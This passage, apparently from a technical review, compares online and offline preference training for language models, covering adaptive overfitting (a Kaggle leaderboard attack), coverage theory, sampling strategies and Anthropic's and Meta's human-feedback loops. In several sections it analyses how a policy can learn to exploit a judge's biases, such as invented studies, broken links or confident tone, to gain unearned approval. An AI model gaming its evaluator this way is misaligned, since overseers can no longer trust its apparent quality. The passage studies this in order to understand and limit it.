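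The algorithm is simple, but its regret has a factor of $K^2$ because it compares all pairs. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) points out that adding rounds cannot remove this factor. Agarwal and his co-authors reduce it by assuming that the options have a consistent ranking, with clearer preferences between options that are further apart. They then need to compare each option with only a random sample of about $\sqrt{K}$ others. The Bradley-Terry model behind DPO meets their conditions, so their assumption is no stronger than DPO's.

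Regret is an awkward measure for most preference training, though, because it counts every poor option tried along the way. That makes sense when patients or live users receive those options, but a paid rater loses nothing by reading a bad answer, and developers mainly care about the final policy. Judged by the final policy, a single round does much better than it does in the table. If $T$ trials are spread evenly over $K$ unrelated options, each option's average is accurate to about $\sqrt{K/T}$, and up to logarithmic factors no sequential learner can guarantee a better final choice in the worst case.

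Adaptivity helped so much in the threshold example because the versions were related, so each verdict ruled out many of them at once. Language-model answers are also related, though less neatly. A rater who dislikes one evasive answer will probably dislike others. The bandit results for unrelated options may therefore understate the value of a second round.

### One adaptive step can overfit a fixed set of verdicts

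A search can also exploit accidents in the verdicts it has seen. Research on *adaptive data analysis* studies this problem. Its standard example comes from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predicted labels for a hidden test set and see what share they got right. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how a contestant could climb the leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject.

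Let the test set have $n$ items, each with the label yes or no. The contestant submits $k$ completely random sets of answers. Each scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or half a percentage point for $n$ = 10,000. The contestant then reverses every set that scored below 50%, so that all of them lean slightly towards the truth on this test set. On average a normally distributed score lies $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from its mean, so each vote on each item is now right with probability

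$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 50.4% for 10,000 items. Finally, the contestant submits the majority vote on each item. The expected surplus of correct votes over half is $0.4k/\sqrt{n}$, and the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is about $\sqrt{k}/2$. The surplus is therefore $0.8\sqrt{k/n}$ standard deviations, and as long as this is small, the normal curve gives

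$$\text{score of the majority vote} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With $k$ = 400, the surplus is 1.6 votes against a standard deviation of 10, and the majority scores about 56%. Its accuracy on new items is still 50%. A contestant who picked the highest-scoring of the 400 random sets would expect a score of only 51.5%, since the best of $k$ fixed guesses gains on the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

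| Random guesses, $k$ | Best single guess | Majority vote | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring guesses instead of reversing them. This halves the number of votes and gives about 4.5 points for the same 400 guesses. They simulated it with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score was strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

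All 400 random guesses can be submitted in one round, because only the final vote depends on the scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a general version of this point. Someone who asks about as many questions as there are data points, all chosen in advance, can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset from the answers. They can then ask one more question for which the dataset gives a badly misleading answer.

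A developer who reuses a fixed set of 10,000 human verdicts faces a similar risk. Suppose the developer scores candidate models by how many of the verdicts they predict correctly. If 400 models are no better than chance and err independently, choosing the best one adds about 1.5 percentage points to measured accuracy through luck alone, while combining them according to their scores could add about 6. A frozen reward model fitted to the same verdicts also picks up their chance patterns, and it can score a policy's outputs any number of times. How much the policy exploits these patterns depends on the reward model's own errors, so the square-root formula doesn't apply directly.

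Collecting fresh data in each round solves the problem. According to Dwork and colleagues, the data needed to answer $m$ questions over $r$ rounds, to a given accuracy, grows as $r \log m$, so each new round needs roughly one new batch of data. In preference training, that batch would be new human judgements. If the policy's answers are checked against a new batch, the policy can't benefit again from chance patterns in an old one.

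Extra rounds with the raters therefore seem to protect only against sampling noise. In this theory, the truth is what the whole population of possible verdicts would show, including any bias the raters share. Extra rounds can thus reduce overfitting to the data while leading the model to exploit the judge more.

Another remedy is to reveal less. Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, which keeps the leaderboard's error small however many submissions arrive. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports that a majority-voting attack can still be very effective against the Ladder, but that adding random noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ to the feedback mostly neutralises the attack. If an ordinary leaderboard added that much fresh noise to every score it reported, the gain from 400 guesses would fall from about 6 points to about 1, though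 the contestant could recover the original gain with about 37 times as many guesses.

### Coverage

An offline dataset can also fail because the best answer to a prompt never appears in its comparisons, so no verdict directly supports that answer. *Coverage* measures how well the data represents the answers a trained policy might write.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two conditions. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ under consideration and every answer $y$,

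$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Here the reference policy also generated the dataset. Global coverage with $C = 100$ means that no candidate policy makes any answer more than 100 times as likely as it was in the data. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. DPO provably needs global coverage for a guarantee of reaching the best policy, while reinforcement learning on a reward model needs only local coverage.

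The difference comes from which answers each method trains on. DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so it doesn't reflect probability drifting to unjudged answers, as could happen in the example about red leaves. Song and colleagues show that when coverage is partial, the KL divergence of a DPO policy can be infinite. Reinforcement learning samples new answers from the current policy, so if probability moves to a strange answer, that answer starts to appear in the samples and the KL penalty counteracts the shift.

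Local coverage can still be poor. With a KL divergence of at most 1, an answer that the new policy writes 10% of the time can be about 22,000 times more likely than it was before, since $0.1 \times \log 22{,}000 \approx 1$. The dataset would contain such an answer about once in 220,000 samples. The guarantee is useful only if the policies within the allowed divergence stay well short of such extremes.

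The reward model here is frozen, so the proof covers the value of fresh samples but not of fresh human verdicts. Song and colleagues also built a hybrid method that trains on the old pairs with DPO and uses fresh, unjudged samples only to control the KL divergence. In their 2024 experiments it beat plain DPO at summarisation, so part of online training's advantage may not require a judge.

Fresh verdicts also help because each round can improve the coverage of the next. Suppose the starting policy writes an excellent kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the ideal policy would write it half the time. A dataset of 5,000 pairs has 10,000 answers, so it contains about ten examples of this kind. If training on them raises the frequency to 10%, the next 5,000 pairs contain about 1,000 examples, and the policy can learn far more precisely when to write such an answer.

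Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let $C$ now stand for a related measure of how poorly the starting policy covers the ideal one, $R$ for the largest distance considered between their parameters, and $\varepsilon$ for the error allowed at the end. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of judgements needed is

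$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $C$ = 10,000, $R$ = 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, offline training needs about a million judgements, and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000 in roughly four rounds. These figures are only orders of magnitude. On-policy training needs fewer judgements because it can deal with poor coverage first and precision later, whereas in offline training the demands of poor coverage and high precision multiply.

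The theorem supports using a few large rounds rather than many small ones. Each round needs at least on the order of $C$ judgements, because a smaller first round may reveal too little about the ideal policy to improve the sampling. Runs with 32 pairs per update may still succeed, because ordinary training carries its progress from one small batch to the next, whereas Kim and colleagues fit the policy to the latest batch alone. They suggest collecting more judgements early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

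Theorists have looked for ways to depend less on the starting policy. Xiong and colleagues use pessimism for offline data, which means distrusting high predicted rewards where there is little evidence. For online data they use optimism, which means seeking feedback on answers that might turn out to be very good. Kim and colleagues report that one of these online algorithms needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $d$, the number of features that describe an answer. Their own algorithm needs only two rounds. It takes half of its answers from the current policy and half from a distribution designed in advance to be as informative as possible about all the features. Choosing carefully which answers to get feedback on can therefore replace many rounds, at least where someone can write the features down.

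### Where the assumptions fail

With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 pieces, so any bound that grows with the number of unrelated options is useless. The theorem of Kim and colleagues avoids this by assuming that the logarithm of the policy changes linearly with a fixed list of features, and that the ideal policy belongs to this family. Nobody can write down such a list for a large language model, and a neural network learns its features during training, so they aren't fixed. The results may describe small changes around a given model reasonably well, but they can't reliably predict how many rounds a whole training run needs.

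The main results also assume that the judge stays the same, so they don't cover self-rewarding training. In the threshold example, a searcher who halves the range discards 5,000 versions after the first verdict. If the raters later receive new instructions and the flip moves into the discarded half, the searcher can't find it with the remaining thirteen questions. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* also analyses rewards that change over time, but only in a bandit problem, where no policy generates the options.

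Even if the judge never changes, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. Kim and colleagues assume that verdicts follow the true reward, and note that the policy will otherwise learn whatever the judge prefers. If the judge overrates confident answers, their saving in judgements also applies to learning that mistake, and the search might obtain the same unearned approval with a small fraction of the judgements. A few well-placed rounds could then make a method considerably stronger, by the definition of attack strength used here, even though it consults the judge far less often than at every step.

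Gradient training also can't jump to an arbitrary question the way the searcher in the threshold example can, because it mostly samples answers close to those the policy already produces. Suppose each round can reach at most 100 versions beyond the most confident one approved so far, and the judge's verdict flips at version 5,000. The search then needs about 50 rounds, however many questions each round includes. The number of rounds a local search like this needs depends on how far the policy moves between rounds, and the $\log \log T$ and $\log T$ results for bandits no longer apply.

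## Which responses the judge is asked to compare

The judge compares only the candidate responses that the sampling policy supplies, so that policy limits which of the judge's preferences and mistakes training can expose. Developers can take the candidates from another model, the starting model, the current policy or several saved versions of it. They can also draw many samples and send the judge only some of them.

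### A flaw that appears once in 1,000 answers

Suppose a judge overrates answers that cite an invented study, and the starting policy writes one such answer in 1,000. With two samples per prompt, the chance that at least one has the flaw is $1 - 0.999^2$, or 0.2%. With 64 samples, it is $1 - 0.999^{64}$, or 6.2%. The next rows show these chances if training makes the flaw 10 times and then 100 times as common.

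| Share of answers with the flaw | Chance of meeting it in 2 samples | Chance in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 99.9% |

With 10,000 prompts, sampling two answers per prompt produces the flaw on about 20 prompts, and sampling 64 produces it on about 620. But the judge then has to score 640,000 answers instead of 20,000, and the flaw is no more common among them. If a training step makes the flaw ten times more common, two samples per prompt produce it on 199 prompts with no extra judgements. A single gradient update would rarely have so large an effect, but a whole round of training might. With a fixed dataset, the number stays at 20 however much the policy changes.

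Drawing more samples changes what the policy learns from. If 0.1% of the policy's answers cite an invented study, the judge always ranks those answers first, and developers keep the top answer of 64, then 6.2% of the preferred answers contain the flaw, 62 times its share of the policy's output. Keeping the better of two answers only doubles that share.

A comparison shows whether the judge favors invented studies only if exactly one of the two answers contains one. For two random samples, the chance of this is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the policy's answers that contain an invented study. The chance peaks at 50% when half of the answers contain one and is only 18% when 90% do. So a policy that almost always invents studies gives the judge few chances to prefer an honest answer, and another model's answers would then be more informative.

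### The same preferences, offline and online

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how much the source of the responses matters when the preference data and the loss stay the same. They used IPO, a relative of DPO. Its loss is $(m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $m$ is the margin defined earlier for DPO, so IPO aims for a fixed margin, while DPO keeps widening it.

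The set-up followed Gao and colleagues. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, first trained on the same pairs and then labelled 32 new pairs from the current policy at each of 4,000 steps. The proxy therefore labelled 128,000 pairs over 4,000 rounds, while the golden model labelled only the original pairs, in a single round, as in offline training.

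The golden model then compared each policy's answers with those of a strong fixed policy, and the researchers plotted the win rate against KL divergence. The win rate rose to a peak and then declined for both online and offline training. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and had a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and small for the other two. Better tuning can't explain online training's advantage, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but only one setting online.

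They went on to test five possible explanations.

A wider range of answers doesn't seem to fully explain the advantage of online training. To test this explanation, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to online training. With random ordering, the policy had the same answers and verdicts but trained on many of them when it was unlikely to write anything similar. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so slightly out-of-date answers still seem to be useful.

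The original answers might have been too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policies write both answers in each pair and used the golden model to label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy and remained far below the policies that had written its data. In theory it should have surpassed them, but the theory assumes that every possible answer can appear in the data. The policy probably fell short because the labels compared excellent answers only with each other, not with the mediocre answers it was writing itself.

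**Classification.** A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a judge by predicting that the answer with the larger implied reward will win. Proxy models reached 70 to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, and offline policies reached about 70%. Online policies wrote better answers but scored slightly below 50% on the fixed pairs. Accuracy was also almost unrelated to answer quality among the offline policies. Offline training often separated the two answers by making both less likely, as in the last row of the example about red leaves.

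The researchers replaced the IPO loss with ordinary imitation of the winning answer. The gap remained on most datasets, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains more of the gap for imitation than for losses that compare two answers.

Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters still did better with online training than with offline training. On two of three tasks, the larger models trained on the shuffled online data came much closer to online performance, but the gap closed more slowly with ordinary offline data.

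A further experiment varied the source of the offline pairs. One dataset paired answers from the starting policy with answers from the online policy after 800 steps, and another paired answers from step 800 with answers from step 4,000. Both offer a clear contrast in quality, but only the one with the starting policy's answers helped much. The original pairs were also hard to improve on, and they too were close to what the starting policy would write, because it had learned to imitate them before preference training. Offline training therefore seems to work best when the judge compares answers that the policy might already write.

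The proxy's mistakes still affected the online policies, because the proxy became less accurate as their answers moved away from its training data. The plots show that training on fresh answers produced higher true quality from the same golden labels, at least in models of that generation. They don't show how highly the proxy rated each policy, so they can't show which kind of training led the proxy to overrate its policies more.

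### Another model's answers

Developers often train on answers from other models because large datasets of them already exist. The judge can then identify good answers that the policy would never have found by itself, but its verdicts give little information about habits that only the policy has.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared training a model on its own answers with training it on another model's. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers. With answers from aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers, not to their quality, though aya-3B is a third of the size and may also have written worse answers.

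Other experiments found the opposite for some models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained models with DPO in two rounds. In each round they used either fixed answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, or the model's own latest answers. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers.

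| Model | Start | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then own | Own, then fixed | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 did best when trained on its own answers throughout. Zephyr started much weaker and did best with fixed answers followed by its own, while Phi-2 hardly improved with either. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs varied examples of answers the judge prefers, because its own samples contain too few good answers to learn from, and that it later benefits more from comparisons between its own good answers.

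They suggest asking the judge to compare the model's own answers with the fixed ones, then training on whichever source wins more often. This check picked the better source in most of their runs. But after Zephyr had trained on its own answers in the first round, the check favoured its own answers for the second, and the fixed ones worked better. The best order may also depend on the loss. With a different loss, training on fixed answers and then on its own made Llama-3 collapse to 12.7%.

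Zephyr's answers were also about three times as long at its best result as at the start. The benchmark corrects for length, but a judge may still score long answers higher for their other features, so some of the 33.3% might not reflect better answers.

### Mixtures of models and checkpoints

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) also provides evidence that other models' answers can help. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on its own answers with the same model trained on UltraFeedback's, and split the AlpacaEval prompts by subject. Training on its own answers gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding. Training on UltraFeedback's answers gave a win rate 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 points higher on personal recommendations. These categories are small, since AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts in total. If a category had 100 prompts,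 the standard error of a single win rate near 30% would be more than 4 points.

An equal mix of UltraFeedback's answers and the model's own did best overall, with 29.4%, compared with 27.9% for UltraFeedback's alone and 27.3% for the model's own alone. Li and Khashabi found the same pattern with a second model and a second dataset, always with the same total number of pairs. They call the model's own answers "on-policy", but the starting model wrote all of them before training. The experiment therefore compares two offline methods and doesn't show whether other models' answers would improve fully online training.

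*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents this kind of mixture as a practical compromise. Before starting or resuming training, developers generate one batch of the model's own answers and add it to existing data, so they don't have to keep consulting a judge while training runs. A single pair can also contain answers from two different models, as in the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 3.

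Mixing old and new checkpoints lets the judge compare the policy's new habits with its earlier ones. The shuffled data of Tang and colleagues was a mixture of this kind, and its weakness was that many of the answers came from versions far from the policy being trained. DPO-Mix-P, one of the methods that Li and Khashabi compared with their own, stays closer to the current policy. It samples from two blends of the current policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

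$$\pi_{\text{ahead}} \propto \pi^{3/2}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}, \qquad \pi_{\text{behind}} \propto \pi^{1/2}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$$

The second blend lies halfway between the two policies on a logarithmic scale, and the first goes past the current policy by half the distance between them. If training has raised the share of answers with invented studies from 0.1% to 1%, the share is about 3% in the first blend and 0.3% in the second. The judge therefore gets examples of a growing habit before the policy produces them as often. An honest judge can correct the habit early, but a judge that prefers such answers will speed up its growth.

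### The best and worst of many samples

A common recipe is to draw $N$ answers from the policy, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to do research on the web, varies this by pairing each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst. This yields about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO.

More samples don't necessarily improve the results. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised the number of samples, $N$, from 5 to 200 for four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and performance on AlpacaEval stalled or fell. To find out why, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores for each prompt and picked answers at seven points: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. This gave 21 kinds of pair, and they trained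 a separate policy on each.

The best pairs usually combined an answer two standard deviations above the mean with an answer two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such pairs gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. Pairing answers one and two standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%. Pairing the maximum with the minimum produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so bad that learning to avoid it teaches the policy little about ordinary answers.

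Their remedy is to keep the best of all $N$ answers but reject the worst of only five. Results then mostly improved as $N$ grew, reaching 49.1% with 400 samples, compared with 42.0% for their own version of the usual recipe. However, they also list a published result of 48.2% for the usual recipe with five samples, so drawing 80 times as many may help only a little.

Selecting answers with extreme scores quickly shows what a reward model scores highest, but the scores alone can't show whether they are right. Xiao and colleagues therefore name their reliance on a strong reward model as a limitation. Human raters can't easily replace it because they would have to read and rank all $N$ answers to every prompt.

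### Higher temperature

Raising the *temperature*, a sampling setting, makes unlikely words more likely. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises the odds between any two possible next words to the power $1/\tau$. Suppose a single choice between two words determines whether a response includes an invented study, and the odds that it does are 1 to 999 at temperature 1. The odds become about 1 to 100 at temperature 1.5 and about 1 to 32 at temperature 2. At 1.5, the flaw would appear in the responses the judge compares about ten times as often as at 1, without any training.

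Raising the temperature also makes every other choice in the answer less reliable. When Li and Khashabi drew four answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%, and the reward model's average score for the answers also fell. Asking the model in words to vary its answers gave an even lower win rate, 21.4%. If a rare habit appears mostly in answers that are bad for other reasons, the judge's rejections don't show how it would judge the same habit in a good answer.

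### Exploration bonuses

Sampling at random wastes judgements on answers whose quality is already clear. One simple way to apply the optimism described earlier is an exploration bonus. The search then looks for answers with a high value of

$$\hat r(x,y) + c\, u(x,y)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ the uncertainty of the prediction and $c$ the size of the bonus. Suppose one answer has a predicted reward of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With $c = 1$ their totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so the second gets priority. If the judge likes it, the policy has found something new. Otherwise the reward model learns not to expect so much from such answers.

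*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as finding the uncertain comparisons that matter most for improving the policy. A reward model may be very uncertain about which of two nonsensical answers is worse, but resolving that uncertainty would do little to improve the policy.

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with labels from a simulated rater, a much larger reward model fitted to real human choices. They compared four ways of collecting up to 200,000 labels:

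- all from the starting policy;
- in about eight rounds, with a new reward model and policy after each;
- in batches of 64, with an update to both models after every batch;
- in the same small batches, but with the reward model's uncertainty guiding which answers go to the rater.

The last method estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several scoring components that share one underlying model. It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Exploration accounts for only part of the gain, since the small batches and a change to the update rule that kept training stable also contributed. The researchers predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

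The same simulated rater supplied the labels and measured the final win rates. The experiment therefore shows that a search can reach the same win rate with a tenth of the judgements, but it can't show how much of that win rate reflects better responses.

The experiment also shows that different judges in one run can see different candidates. In the version without guided exploration, the policy writes 16 answers per prompt, and the rater sees two of them, chosen at random. The reward model scores all 16, and the policy trains on the highest and lowest as well as on the rater's pair. If 1 in 1,000 answers had a particular flaw, the reward model would score an answer with that flaw on 1.6% of prompts, and the rater would see one on 0.2%.

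### Choosing pairs for uncertainty

Developers can also keep the sampling unchanged and send the judge only the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, had a Llama-3-8B policy write eight answers to each prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs. Before any judging, they computed the margin between the policy's implied rewards for the two answers in each pair. A small margin means these rewards give little indication of which answer the judge will prefer. They used a reward model in place of a human rater.

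Labelling the pair with the smallest margin worked better than labelling a random pair, and labelling the pair with the largest margin worked worse. In another test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to 15,000 others made the policy worse. Over several rounds, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins kept producing gains, while random pairs soon stopped helping. With a fixed budget, collecting more labels in early rounds worked better than collecting more in later ones.

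The policy's confidence was only weakly related to how well it predicted the judge's verdict. It was right for about 63% of the pairs with the largest margins and 55% of those with the smallest. Many confident predictions were wrong, and a judge who sees only uncertain pairs cannot correct them.

The same blind spot matters when people check the work of an AI judge. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels a fixed set of pairs, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The labels most likely to be wrong are those that the reward model's scores contradict or barely support, so people label mainly those pairs. On two public datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work.

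The method works well for scattered mistakes because they conflict with the pattern in the other labels, but a consistent mistake is part of that pattern. If the language model nearly always prefers answers with invented studies, the reward model learns the same preference, and its confident predictions match the wrong labels. People check some of the confident pairs, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the whole dataset, or fewer than 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. If one confident pair in 500 contained an invented study, even 100 checks would miss all of them about 82% of the time.

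## Human labels collected in batches

Developers who train on human preferences usually work in a loop. Raters talk to the current model and compare its answers. The developers then retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, train a new policy against it, and repeat the process with that policy. A few experiments collected fresh human labels during training in 2017 and 2019, and by 2022 developers were using the loop on larger systems. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for example, ran it twice with agents that build towers on request in a simulated world, starting from 55,000 recorded attempts.

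The usual reason for the loop is that reward models become unreliable on very good answers. The first reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, few of which are very good, so it has little basis for ranking the better answers that later policies write. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the loop effective but expensive and slow.

### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early loop of this kind for a chat assistant. Raters wrote messages to a model with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic collected these comparisons in three stages, and its final reward model found the later ones harder to predict:

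| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| The starting model, usually the best of 16 by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

In the third stage, Anthropic gave the raters new policies about once a week for five weeks and collected an average of roughly 4,400 comparisons a week. It trained new reward models and policies each time instead of continuing with the old ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the company also kept several versions in use at once, including some from earlier weeks.

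Raters preferred the resulting policies to ones trained without the third stage. But the newer policies were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To remove these advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and equal numbers of comparisons. One policy's reward model learned from the 44,000 comparisons of the first stage, and the other's from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

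This is good evidence that human judgements are more useful when some of them are about answers from improved models. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 stage, which needed only one extra round. The later labels may also have been better, because the pool of raters changed during the project and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. The two policies also trained on partly different prompts, since each run took some of its prompts from its own comparisons.

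It is also unclear how much of the policy's extra approval reflected better responses. The final comparisons came from the same kind of raters as the labels. These raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. If a policy had learned from the loop to invent more links, these raters might well have counted that as an improvement.

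The reward models weren't fully reliable either. Even with five weeks of fresh labels, raters' preference for the new policies grew less over training than the reward models predicted.

### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta ran a much larger loop for Llama 2 in 2023, with 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Raters wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model, and rated the difference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added raters and they got faster.

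| Batches | Comparisons | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 138,360 | 10% |
| 6 to 10 | 501,333 | 35% |
| 11 to 14 | 778,398 | 55% |

Most of the judgements therefore came late. Yang and colleagues got better results from labelling more pairs in early rounds, but their judge was a reward model, so they didn't have to hire human labellers.

Meta trained five main versions of the policy during this time. If each version wrote the answers for two or three batches, the raters saw answers from about six versions, including the one from before preference training, so the number of adaptive rounds with people was closer to six than to 14.

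Meta trained the first versions with rejection sampling. The latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the next version learned to imitate the highest-scoring ones. After the fourth version, Meta added a stage of PPO. According to *Llama 2*, this stage took 200 to 400 iterations with 512 answers each, so the reward model scored about 100,000 to 200,000 answers. An iteration took about five and a half minutes on the largest model, so the whole stage took 18 to 37 hours. The policy could change a great deal in that time without any new human judgements.

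Meta considered fresh comparisons necessary before each version because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers from a policy it was not trained on. To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. This is fairly weak evidence against overoptimisation, because Meta's own reward models were also trained on public data and could share the general model's errors.

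Comparisons between the final Llama 2 model and ChatGPT give some idea of how much the choice of judge mattered. Meta's reward models favoured Llama 2 the most. GPT-4 favoured it less, but still preferred it more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators preferred it on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% a tie, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The prompts weren't the same across judges, so these figures don't measure how much of the reward models' approval was unearned. But the order is what one would expect if the policy had learned some preferences specific to its reward models.

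### Why more pairs became nearly equal

Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply, while the share with a significantly better answer fell. Meta attributes this to the model's improvement, which meant raters increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Bai and colleagues give a similar explanation for the falling accuracy of their reward model.

Better answers probably contributed, but the ratings can't confirm it, because raters would also call two equally bad answers nearly equal. Meta also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, new raters joined throughout, and the variants that wrote the two answers may have become more alike. Comparing answers from an old version and a new one gives better evidence of improvement. Meta collected some of these comparisons without extra labeling by using both versions to write answers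 for the next batch.

Near-equal pairs also reduce what a developer learns from each judgement. Suppose that a share $p$ of raters would prefer the more popular of two answers, and the developer doesn't yet know which answer that is. A single verdict then provides

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits of information about it.

| Raters who prefer the more popular answer | Information from one verdict |
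|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 55% | 0.007 bits |

A label on a pair where one answer is preferred 55% of the time carries about a twentieth as much information as a label on a pair where one is preferred 73% of the time. Meta's reward model also had difficulty with close pairs. On its helpfulness test, it agreed with the raters 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had called the two nearly equal.

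There is much less to learn from a pair when the judge has no clear preference. Yang and colleagues found that labelling was especially useful for pairs the policy was uncertain about, but the judge might still have had a strong preference on those pairs.

Biases also have more influence when two answers are close in quality. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and add 0.3 points to any answer that sounds confident. A cautious answer that is 1 point better than a confident one still leads by 0.7 and wins 67% of the time. If it is only 0.1 points better, it falls 0.2 points behind and wins 45% of the time, so the same bias now changes which answer wins more often. Late in a loop, approval could therefore keep rising mainly because the policy is learning what raters wrongly reward.

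### Different data for the reward model and the policy

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new human comparisons in each. Raters compared answers from two models, which Meta had trained on different data or with different methods to make the answers more varied. Raters could also edit the better answer, and the edited version ranked above both originals. Editing lets people add answers that none of the models would have written, so the sampling policy limits the search for better answers less than usual.

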